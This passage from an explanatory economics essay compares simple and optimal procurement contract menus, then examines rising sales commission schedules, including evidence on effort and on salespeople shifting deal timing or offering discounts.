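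(v m − m²/2)/Δ.

This is largest at m = v, where it equals v²/(2Δ). A higher price would bring in more suppliers, but the government would have to pay it to all those who had already accepted.

Under the full curve, effort falls steadily from 2v to zero as u rises from 0 to 2v. The fee covers effort cost and an equal rent, so it is e²/(2v), and the government saves e − e²/(2v) on each supplier. Adding this up over all effort levels from 0 to 2v and dividing by Δ gives

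(2v² − 4v²/3)/Δ = 2v²/(3Δ).

The ratio of the two savings is 3/4 when Δ is at least 2v. The pair does better when the range is narrower, achieving 86 per cent of the best saving when Δ equals v and 98 per cent when Δ is 0.4v.

For the ship, v is 5 and the best fixed price is 100. Suppliers with innate costs up to 105 accept it and exert full effort, while the rest choose reimbursement and exert none. The next table includes another pair, in which the supplier can choose reimbursement alone or reimbursement plus two-thirds of the amount by which its cost falls below 103.3.

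| What the government offers | Who cuts costs | Average payment | Share of best saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reimbursement only | nobody | 110.00 | 0% |
| Fixed price of 115 only | everyone | 115.00 | a loss |
| Fixed price of 100 or reimbursement | innate cost up to 105 | 109.38 | 75% |
| Two-thirds of savings or reimbursement | innate cost up to 106.7 | 109.26 | 89% |
| Full curve | innate cost up to 110 | 109.17 | 100% |

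Replacing the fixed-price pair with the full curve saves the government about 0.2 per cent of the ship's price. A government that could see innate costs would pay only 105 on average, so even the best curve recovers only a sixth of the extra amount the government pays because those costs are hidden. A better estimate of the supplier's cost could easily be worth more than a better-shaped schedule.

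### When high costs are likely

Rogerson's result depends on the uniform distribution. In *Simple Cost-Sharing Contracts*, Chu and Sappington (2007) assume that the share of suppliers with innate cost below a given point equals the fraction of the range below that point, raised to a power δ. A δ of 1 gives the uniform distribution, and a larger δ makes high costs more likely. The table shows the share of the best saving that each pair achieves when the range of innate costs is 20 times the net gain from full effort.

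| δ | Suppliers in the costlier half of the range | Fixed price or reimbursement | Cost sharing or reimbursement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 24% | 91% | 94% |
| 1 | 50% | 75% | 89% |
| 2 | 75% | 50% | 84% |
| 4 | 94% | 19% | 80% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.6% | 77% |

When most suppliers are expensive, the best curve induces moderate effort from a wide range of them. A fixed price can induce only full effort. It has to be high to attract the expensive suppliers, so the cheaper ones collect a large rent.

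Equal sharing works better than a fixed price because it reduces the supplier's rent by more than it reduces the net gain. As in the base model, a supplier who keeps half of each saving still produces three quarters of the net gain. A supplier whose innate cost is lower by 1 earns 1 more under a fixed price, but only 0.5 more under equal sharing.

Chu and Sappington prove that, for any δ and any width of range, the best pair of cost sharing and reimbursement secures more than 2/e, or about 73 per cent, of the best saving in this family of distributions. They also simulated bell-shaped distributions, for which they have no proof. In these simulations, the fixed-price pair sometimes secured as little as 1 per cent of the best saving, while the cost-sharing pair never fell below about 78 per cent.

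Some of these failures matter little, because a government facing mostly expensive suppliers may gain almost nothing from any incentive, but others are costlier. Suppose innate cost ranges from 100 to 150, δ is 10 and full effort is still worth 5. The best fixed price is 145, which every supplier accepts, and it saves the government 0.45 on average. Letting every supplier keep 55 per cent of its savings, with a suitable fixed payment, saves 1.49, compared with 1.50 under the full curve.

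Real cost distributions seem to suit the fixed-price pair better. Garrett (2021), in *Payoff implications of incentive contracting*, observes that studies of water utilities, urban transport and electric utilities often find many firms with similar costs and a long tail of inefficient ones. With such a distribution, the government can reimburse the inefficient firms' costs and avoid paying a high fixed price to everyone else.

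The electricity study, Abito's *Measuring the Welfare Gains from Optimal Incentive Regulation* (2019), uses data on US utilities from 1988 to 1999. Regulators periodically reset a utility's prices to cover its costs. Between these reviews prices were essentially fixed, so the utility kept what it saved. Fuel efficiency was more than 4 per cent lower in review years, and Abito uses the difference to separate effort from innate efficiency.

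In Abito's simulation, Laffont and Tirole's best menu raised welfare by $686 million a year, equivalent to an 11 per cent cut in electricity prices. Letting firms choose between one fixed price and full reimbursement achieved at least 65 per cent of that gain. The best fixed price was so low that only the lowest-cost quarter of firms would accept it. Rogerson's guarantee of three quarters of the gain does not apply here, because Abito estimates a skewed distribution, uses an exponential effort cost and counts the damage from pollution.

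### When the government does not know the cost of effort

The government must know the cost of effort at every level to calculate the curve, but it needs to know much less to choose a fixed price. A supplier accepts a fixed price if its innate cost minus the net gain from its best effort is no more than that price, regardless of what lower levels of effort cost.

Suppose the government knows that this net gain is 5 but wrongly believes that effort cost is quadratic. In fact, each unit of cost reduction costs the supplier 0.9, up to a maximum reduction of 50. The table gives the average saving on the ship compared with reimbursement.

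| Offer | Quadratic effort cost | 0.9 per unit, up to 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed price of 100 or reimbursement | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Two-thirds of savings or reimbursement | 0.74 | −0.19 |
| Full curve, with a fixed price of 100 as its steepest option | 0.83 | 0.35 |

A supplier who keeps two-thirds of each unit saved will not spend 0.9 units to save it. The government then pays a bonus to suppliers whose costs were already low and gets no effort in return. Under the full curve, some suppliers take the fixed price and exert effort, while others collect a fee and exert none.

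Garrett (2014), in *Robustness of simple menus of contracts in cost-based procurement*, proves a general result of this kind. The buyer knows the distribution of innate costs, which it may have learned from past reimbursement contracts, but can't assign probabilities to the supplier's possible effort costs. A menu offering a choice between one fixed price and cost reimbursement then gives the lowest worst-case expected payment. Other schemes sometimes tie with it, but any that lowers the buyer's expected payment under one possible effort cost raises it under another. A worst-case test also favoured a simple contract in the previous section, but that contract was a share of output.

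Garrett's 2021 paper considers an outside analyst who knows the distribution of innate costs but not the cost of effort, and who expects the government to learn the cost of effort and then choose the best contract. Because suppliers may hardly respond to incentives, the analyst cannot predict how much the government will save, only a minimum saving for any given level of supplier rent. This minimum rises with the rent.

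If innate costs are uniformly distributed, the government's expected saving is at least as large as the supplier's expected rent. In the ship example, the two are equal, at 0.83 each. If innate costs ranged only from 100 to 105, the government would save 2.92 and the supplier would earn 1.67. For Chu and Sappington's distributions, the minimum saving is the rent divided by δ, so the guaranteed saving is larger relative to the rent when low costs are more likely.

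Garrett connects this to British utilities, which the government privatised in the 1980s and regulated with stronger incentives. The utilities made large profits while the public was thought to have gained little, so Tony Blair's government imposed a windfall tax. Under a well-designed contract, large profits would have meant a sizeable gain for the public too. The result can't show whether the British contracts were well designed.

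### Contracts that governments use

Most real contracts resemble one of the two ends of Laffont and Tirole's menu. *Contract Types* (Manuel, 2014), written for the US Congress, divides federal procurement contracts into fixed-price and cost-reimbursement. *Simple menus of cost-based contracts with monotone optimal effort* (An and Zhang, 2018) describes most contracts in practice as variants of these two types, with examples from Indian software, US Air Force engines and French transport.

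This is weaker support for Rogerson's menu than it seems, because his menu lets the supplier choose the contract. In US defence purchasing, the type of contract tends to depend on the product, with fixed prices for goods that are easy to specify and reimbursement for complex ones. Sometimes a government changes its general policy instead. Euske and Wang report in *Cost Efficiency of Defense Procurement* that the French armaments agency moved from cost-plus to fixed-price contracts in the late 1980s to control overruns.

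Researchers at the Washington think tank CSIS compared US defence contracts completed between 2007 and 2013. The Defense Department was more likely to terminate fixed-price contracts than cost-based ones, but fixed-price contracts did not systematically exceed their cost ceilings more often. Because buyers don't assign contract types at random, the comparison is weak evidence of how much effort a fixed price induces.

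Fixed prices also have a cost that the model leaves out. *Procurement Choices and Infrastructure Costs* finds that contracts demanding near-certain delivery on time and on budget carry a disproportionate price premium. It attributes the premium to uncertainty, which bidders price into their offers, and warns that the premium may more than offset the efficiency gains. This favours cost sharing over a fixed price, because a supplier who bears two-thirds of an overrun faces only four-ninths of the variance it would face under a fixed price.

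The predicted curvature is harder to find. Chu and Sappington (2009), in *Procurement contracts*, point out that many real contracts make payment a concave function of realised cost, whereas Laffont and Tirole's theory requires a convex one. When the government reimburses costs up to a ceiling, for example, the payment rises one for one with cost until it reaches the ceiling, then stays flat. Chu and Sappington show that such contracts can be optimal if suppliers find it easier to cut costs that start out high. The government may then want the strongest incentives where costs are highest, the reverse of the ship example.

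The same change can undermine the simple menu. An and Zhang find that a fixed price with a reimbursement option can do very poorly when the best level of effort rises with a supplier's innate cost and the government wants effort from only some suppliers. A fixed price first attracts the suppliers with the lowest innate costs, and in this case those suppliers can save the least through effort.

British regulators did offer companies a menu close to the theoretical one. Oxera's *Menu regulation* (2008) traces it to a version of Laffont and Tirole's model with a continuous range of contracts. Each contract combined a share of any savings with an additional payment, like the share and fee in the ship example. In energy regulation, the menu was called the information quality incentive.

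In theory, the regulator designs the menu from a distribution of costs that the company cannot influence. But in the first round of Britain's current system of energy price controls, according to Utility Week, the regulator Ofgem based many companies' benchmarks partly on their resubmitted plans, though it gave more weight to its own estimates. A company could therefore hope to get a more generous benchmark by submitting a higher forecast, which weakens the menu's reward for an honest forecast.

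Ofgem (2018) considered making the menu simpler and less sensitive to company forecasts, for example by publishing its terms in advance, and also considered replacing it with other cost-sharing rules. The loss from offering less choice may be small. Brown and Sappington (2018), in *Employing Simple Cost-Sharing Policies to Motivate the Efficient Implementation of Distributed Energy*, model contracts for electricity distributors and find that letting the company choose among several sharing rules typically gains very little over setting a single well-chosen rule.

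## Sales commissions that rise with sales

Many companies pay their sales staff on the convex terms that theory recommends, though governments rarely buy on such terms. *Kinks as Goals* (Kuhn and Yu, 2021) cites a 1989 source that found rising commission rates in 53 per cent of sales pay plans, and a 2017 source that found them in most. The blog post *Sales "bunching" and high-powered commission rates* gives a typical plan for software sales, in which the rate rises from 2 per cent at $100,000 in sales to 8 per cent at $1 million and 25 per cent at $8 million.

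Selling also fits the model of hidden effort well. *Homogenous Contracts for Heterogeneous Agents* (Daljord, Misra and Nair, 2015) describes a contact lens maker that can count its salespeople's visits to doctors but cannot see how hard they promote the lenses. An unmotivated salesperson can sign in with the receptionist and leave.

### How steps approximate a curve

Suppose a firm pays 2 per cent on the first $100,000 of sales in a quarter, 4 per cent on the second, 6 per cent on the third, 8 per cent on the fourth and 10 per cent on everything above $400,000. With sales x and pay in thousands of dollars, the quadratic schedule

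w(x) = 0.01x + 0.0002x²/2

pays the same at each threshold.

| Sales in the quarter | Pay under the steps | Pay under the curve | Slope of the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $1,000 | $750 | 2% |
| $100,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 | 3% |
| $150,000 | $4,000 | $3,750 | 4% |
| $200,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 | 5% |
| $300,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 | 7% |
| $400,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 | 9% |
| $500,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 | 11% |

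For sales up to $500,000, the steps pay at most $250 more than the curve. If the firm halved both the width of each band and each increase in the rate, the largest gap would shrink to a quarter of that. At higher sales the two schedules diverge, because the steps stay at 10 per cent while the curve keeps getting steeper. At about $5 million a quarter, the curve would pay more than a dollar for each extra dollar of sales.

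### Quotas and forecasts

Rao applied the theory of hidden ability to sales forces in 1990. In the model, each salesperson picks a commission rate together with a quota. The menu of straight lines that reproduced x²/4 can take the same form, because the line θx − θ² equals θ(x − θ), a commission of θ on sales above a quota of θ. Someone of ability 0.5 picks a 50 per cent commission and a quota of 0.5, while someone of ability 0.8 picks 80 per cent and 0.8. A salesperson who misses the quota owes the firm money, which the firm can deduct from salary.

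When a firm bases quotas on its salespeople's own forecasts, they have a reason to forecast low, since a low forecast brings an easy quota. *Salesforce Incentives, Market Information, and Production/Inventory Planning* (Chen, 2005) analyses a remedy that Gonik reported in 1978 and said had worked well at IBM in Brazil. Each salesperson submits a forecast, and pay depends on both the forecast and actual sales.

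A simple scheme of this kind pays 5 per cent of the forecast, plus 3 per cent of any sales above it or minus 8 per cent of any shortfall. A salesperson who knows she will sell $100,000 earns $5,000 if she forecasts that amount, $4,600 if she forecasts $80,000, and $4,400 if she forecasts $120,000.

In Chen's model, sales are the sum of effort, a market condition that only the salesperson knows, and noise. The salesperson is risk-averse, and her cost of effort is half its square. The firm has to decide how much to produce before it sees demand, so an honest forecast also saves it money on stock. In Chen's numerical tests, a menu of linear contracts earned the firm more than Gonik's scheme. Chen attributes this to the fact that Gonik's scheme can't induce different effort in different markets. In the example above, a salesperson in any market who sells a little more and raises her forecast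 to match earns 5 per cent on the increase, so everyone works for the same rate. With a menu of linear contracts, the firm can offer a higher rate to salespeople in better markets.

A firm can also change its staff instead of its schedule. Daljord and colleagues simulated a plan that gave 58 contact lens salespeople the same commission rate. The firm earned much less under this plan than under individually tailored ones. But if it could let seven of the 58 go and then reset the rate, its profit came very close to that under tailored plans.

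### Why moving a sale pays

A plan that counts sales from zero each quarter rewards staff for when they sell as well as how much. Suppose someone sells $500,000 over two quarters. The table compares the stepped plan with a straight commission of 3.6 per cent.

| First quarter | Second quarter | Total pay under the steps | Total pay at 3.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250,000 | $250,000 | $18,000 | $18,000 |
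| $100,000 | $400,000 | $22,000 | $18,000 |
| $0 | $500,000 | $30,000 | $18,000 |

The salesperson can raise her pay by two-thirds by moving sales between quarters, without selling more. Under the quadratic schedule, moving an amount m between two otherwise equal quarters adds k m² to total pay. Noise with standard deviation m in each of the two quarters would add the same amount on average. Barron and colleagues prove that, if the firm must keep one schedule throughout, an agent who can shift output over time poses the same problem for the firm as one who can gamble.

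The firm loses more than the extra commission if staff can also set prices. Suppose a salesperson has sold $300,000 this quarter, expects to sell $100,000 next quarter, and has one more $100,000 deal that she could close in either. She earns 8 per cent on the deal if she closes it now and 4 per cent if she waits. She would therefore rather offer the customer a 20 per cent discount to sign now, and earn $6,400, than wait and earn $4,000 at full price. The discount loses the firm $20,000 in revenue, and the firm pays $2,400 more in commission. With a straight commission, she would have no reason to offer the discount.

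### Evidence on timing

A surge in sales at the end of a quarter could reflect extra effort or a shift in when sales are made. Suppose sales would be 100 each month under a straight commission.

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight commission | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 |
| Shifted timing only | 60 | 100 | 140 | 300 |
| Extra effort only | 100 | 100 | 140 | 340 |

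The last month looks the same in both of the lower rows, so a researcher has to look for a dip at the start of the next quarter to tell them apart. But a dip could mean either that staff have run out of orders to book or that they are working less after the deadline.

Oyer (1998), in *Fiscal year ends and nonlinear incentive contracts*, looked for this pattern in US data from 1985 to 1992. Companies end their fiscal years in different months, which helps separate the effect of pay from that of the seasons. Manufacturers sold more at the end of their fiscal year than in the middle, and less at the beginning. Chung, Steenburgh and Sudhir (2013), in *Do Bonuses Enhance Sales Productivity?*, report that Oyer concluded that the harm from manipulated timing outweighs the benefit of quotas. But the data are company totals, which do not show what any salesperson earned for a given order. Steenburgh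 reached the opposite conclusion in 2008 from individual sales records, and found that adding those records together could have produced a result like Oyer's.

*The Cost of High-Powered Incentives* (Larkin, 2014) comes closer to a test of convex pay because it studies a software vendor whose commission rates rose with sales. The sample covered nearly 8,000 deals by 412 salespeople over seven years (Kwak, 2014, *The Cost of Comp Plans*). The salespeople accepted significantly lower prices in quarters when closing a deal would earn them more. Larkin estimates that this mispricing cost the vendor 6 to 8 per cent of revenue.

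This is strong evidence of the behaviour in the discount example, at a firm where staff could influence both price and timing. It doesn't measure the plan's net cost, because the same rising rates may also have led staff to find more customers.

### Evidence on effort

Chung and colleagues studied 348 people who sold durable office products for a large company from 1999 to 2001. The salespeople received an average salary of $3,585 a month and a commission of 1.5 per cent. Those who met the quota received a bonus of $1,500 in each of the first three quarters and $4,000 at the end of the year. The company also paid an overachievement commission of 3 per cent on revenue beyond the annual quota, with no upper limit.

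If staff had been moving orders between quarters, those far short of quota should have delayed orders until the following month, and those close to it should have brought orders forward. The researchers found no significant sign of this, and managers said they watched staff closely to prevent it.

The researchers then estimated a model of how hard people worked as they approached their quotas, and used it to simulate other plans. Removing the overachievement commission cut simulated revenue by 13.3 per cent but profit by only about 2 per cent, because the company also paid out less. Revenue fell by about 17 per cent for the most productive group and by 7 per cent for the least productive.

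The simulation that comes closest to testing the shape of the pay schedule replaced the whole plan with a straight commission that cost the company the same in total pay. The actual plan brought in 4 per cent more revenue than the straight commission. Bonuses account for some of that difference, so the 4 per cent does not measure the effect of the rising rate alone.

A numerical example from the same study shows how a bonus can reduce what a firm pays for effort. Suppose effort e produces sales of e and costs the salesperson e². A commission of 10 per unit leads her to sell 5 units. Adding a bonus of 30 for selling 10 units leads her to sell 10, for total pay of 130. A straight commission would have to be 20 per unit, or 200 in all, to lead her to sell that many. The quadratic schedule 10x + x²/2, where x is her sales, would also lead her to sell 10 units, for 150, which is less than the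 straight commission but more than the commission with the bonus.

Chung and colleagues assumed that the staff's effort cost was quadratic, as did Daljord and colleagues. Neither team observed that cost, and both inferred effort from how sales changed with distance from a quota. Their results therefore aren't evidence that effort cost is quadratic. The simulations also depend on this assumption, because staff would respond less to a higher commission rate if the cost were cubic.

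The estimates also suggest that a single curve would be hard to match to everyone's cost. Among the 58 contact lens salespeople, the estimated cost parameter ranged from about 0.005 to 0.101, a factor of 20. Unless differences in productivity offset this, a curve that suited the typical salesperson would be far too steep for the one with the lowest cost.

### Clothing shops, contact lenses and cars

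Kuhn and Yu studied sales staff who could hardly shift the timing of sales. In 2016, a Chinese menswear company paid the teams in 103 shops according to their total monthly sales. Each shop's target was its sales in the same month of 2015. When a team reached the target, each member received a payment worth about 3.5 per cent of monthly pay, and the commission rate rose to 1.5 times the basic rate. It rose to 1.8 times the basic rate at 130 per cent of the target, and to twice the basic rate at 160 per cent.

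Whether a threshold was within reach on the last day of a month was largely luck. Average sales were higher on the last days when a threshold was within reach. Shop customers walk in and buy on the spot, so the difference probably reflects effort, though teams may have shifted some of that effort from earlier in the month.

Many teams stopped at or near thresholds where only the commission rate rose. Standard theory predicts the opposite, because a team willing to work up to the threshold at the lower rate should be willing to go further at the higher one. Kuhn and Yu think that teams treated the thresholds as shared goals, and that pay slips labelling their results "Good", "Excellent" or "Superb" encouraged this. If so, a smooth quadratic schedule would lose some of the effect of the steps, because it has no thresholds to aim for.

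The contact lens maker instead dropped its quotas. Its old plan paid commission only on sales between a quota and a ceiling, reset each quarter, and could raise the quota of a salesperson who had done well. Rigoglioso (2011) reports that Misra and Nair modelled each salesperson's behaviour and worked with managers on a plan without quotas. After the company introduced it in 2009, revenue rose by 9 per cent, or about $1 million a month.

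This is a rare case of a firm acting on such a model, but it does not isolate the effect of convex pay compared with linear pay. The old plan was convex at the quota and concave at the ceiling. A salesperson who had already earned the maximum gained by delaying further orders, whereas a rate that keeps rising creates the opposite incentive. Chung and colleagues blame the old plan's poor performance on the ceiling and on the way good results led to higher quotas, and a quadratic schedule has neither feature. The 9 per cent is a change over time, so it may also include other influences on sales.

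A much larger experiment did use random assignment, but to test when staff should receive their bonuses. Of 294 car dealerships, one group got bonuses after meeting targets, and the other got them in advance and had to return them if they fell short. Pierce's *The Negative Consequences of Loss-Framed Performance Incentives* reports that paying in advance reduced sales by about 5 per cent and cost $45 million in revenue over four months. Olin Business School's *Research reveals claw-back bonus schemes can lead to big losses* (2024) traces the fall to the group of car models with small bonuses. The researchers link the result to stronger incentives to game the scheme. The trial shows that such gaming can outweigh any gain in motivation, but because both groups had the same financial incentives, it can't show whether a curved commission schedule would work better than a linear one.

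### Reducing the gains from timing

A firm can lengthen the pay period. Suppose it replaced the quarterly curve with an annual one that paid the same to someone with steady sales. The annual curve would have a quarter of the curvature, so moving $150,000 in sales across a year end would earn a salesperson $1,125, compared with $4,500 for moving it across a quarter end. Staff would also have only one date a year to exploit.

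The drawback is that people who start the year badly may give up. In the simulations by Chung and colleagues, removing the quarterly bonuses and keeping the annual one cut revenue by 5 per cent. The change most affected the least productive staff, who needed the shorter goals to stay within reach of the annual quota.

Chen (2000), in *Sales-Force Incentives and Inventory Management*, separates how often a firm evaluates its staff from the length of the sales period it counts. For example, a firm could pay staff each month based on sales over the previous three months. No single date would then matter more than any other, and steadier demand would reduce the cost of holding stock. But under a convex schedule, staff would still earn more by bunching their deals.

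Under a straight commission, staff gain nothing from timing their sales. Whether that is worth giving up the rising rate depends on what staff control. Larkin's 6 to 8 per cent and the 4 per cent from Chung and colleagues come from different firms and measure different things, so one can't be subtracted from the other. But they suggest that a straight commission makes more sense for software, where staff can offer discounts to change when customers buy, than for a clothing shop. A firm that wants to keep rising rates can also stop its salespeople from setting discounts, as the contact lens maker did. Some firms have another reason to keep rising rates. The menswear company told Kuhn and Yu that its higher rates helped to retain its best staff.

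Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, consider schedules that the agent cannot predict. Their agent divides effort between two tasks and knows which is easier, while the principal wants him to balance the two. If she announces how much each task pays, he concentrates too much on the easier one. She can instead commit to choosing at random between two linear schedules, one paying more for the first task and the other paying more for the second. A risk-averse agent then works on both tasks to reduce his risk.

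The principal must pay the agent more to accept the added risk. Ederer and colleagues find that the random scheme does better than any announced menu of linear contracts in some cases, such as when the agent only slightly prefers one task, or when he is very risk-averse and the principal measures performance accurately. It does worse if the agent has no private information about his preferences, if he is not risk-averse enough, or if the principal doesn't care much about balance.

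Their model is about tasks rather than dates, but a sales firm could borrow the idea by drawing the last day of each quarter at random. Staff could then no longer time deals to a known deadline. However, they could still close several deals on the same day, so that all of them count in the same quarter and earn the higher rates. Randomness also deters only people who dislike risk, and Chung and colleagues found no significant risk aversion among the staff they studied.
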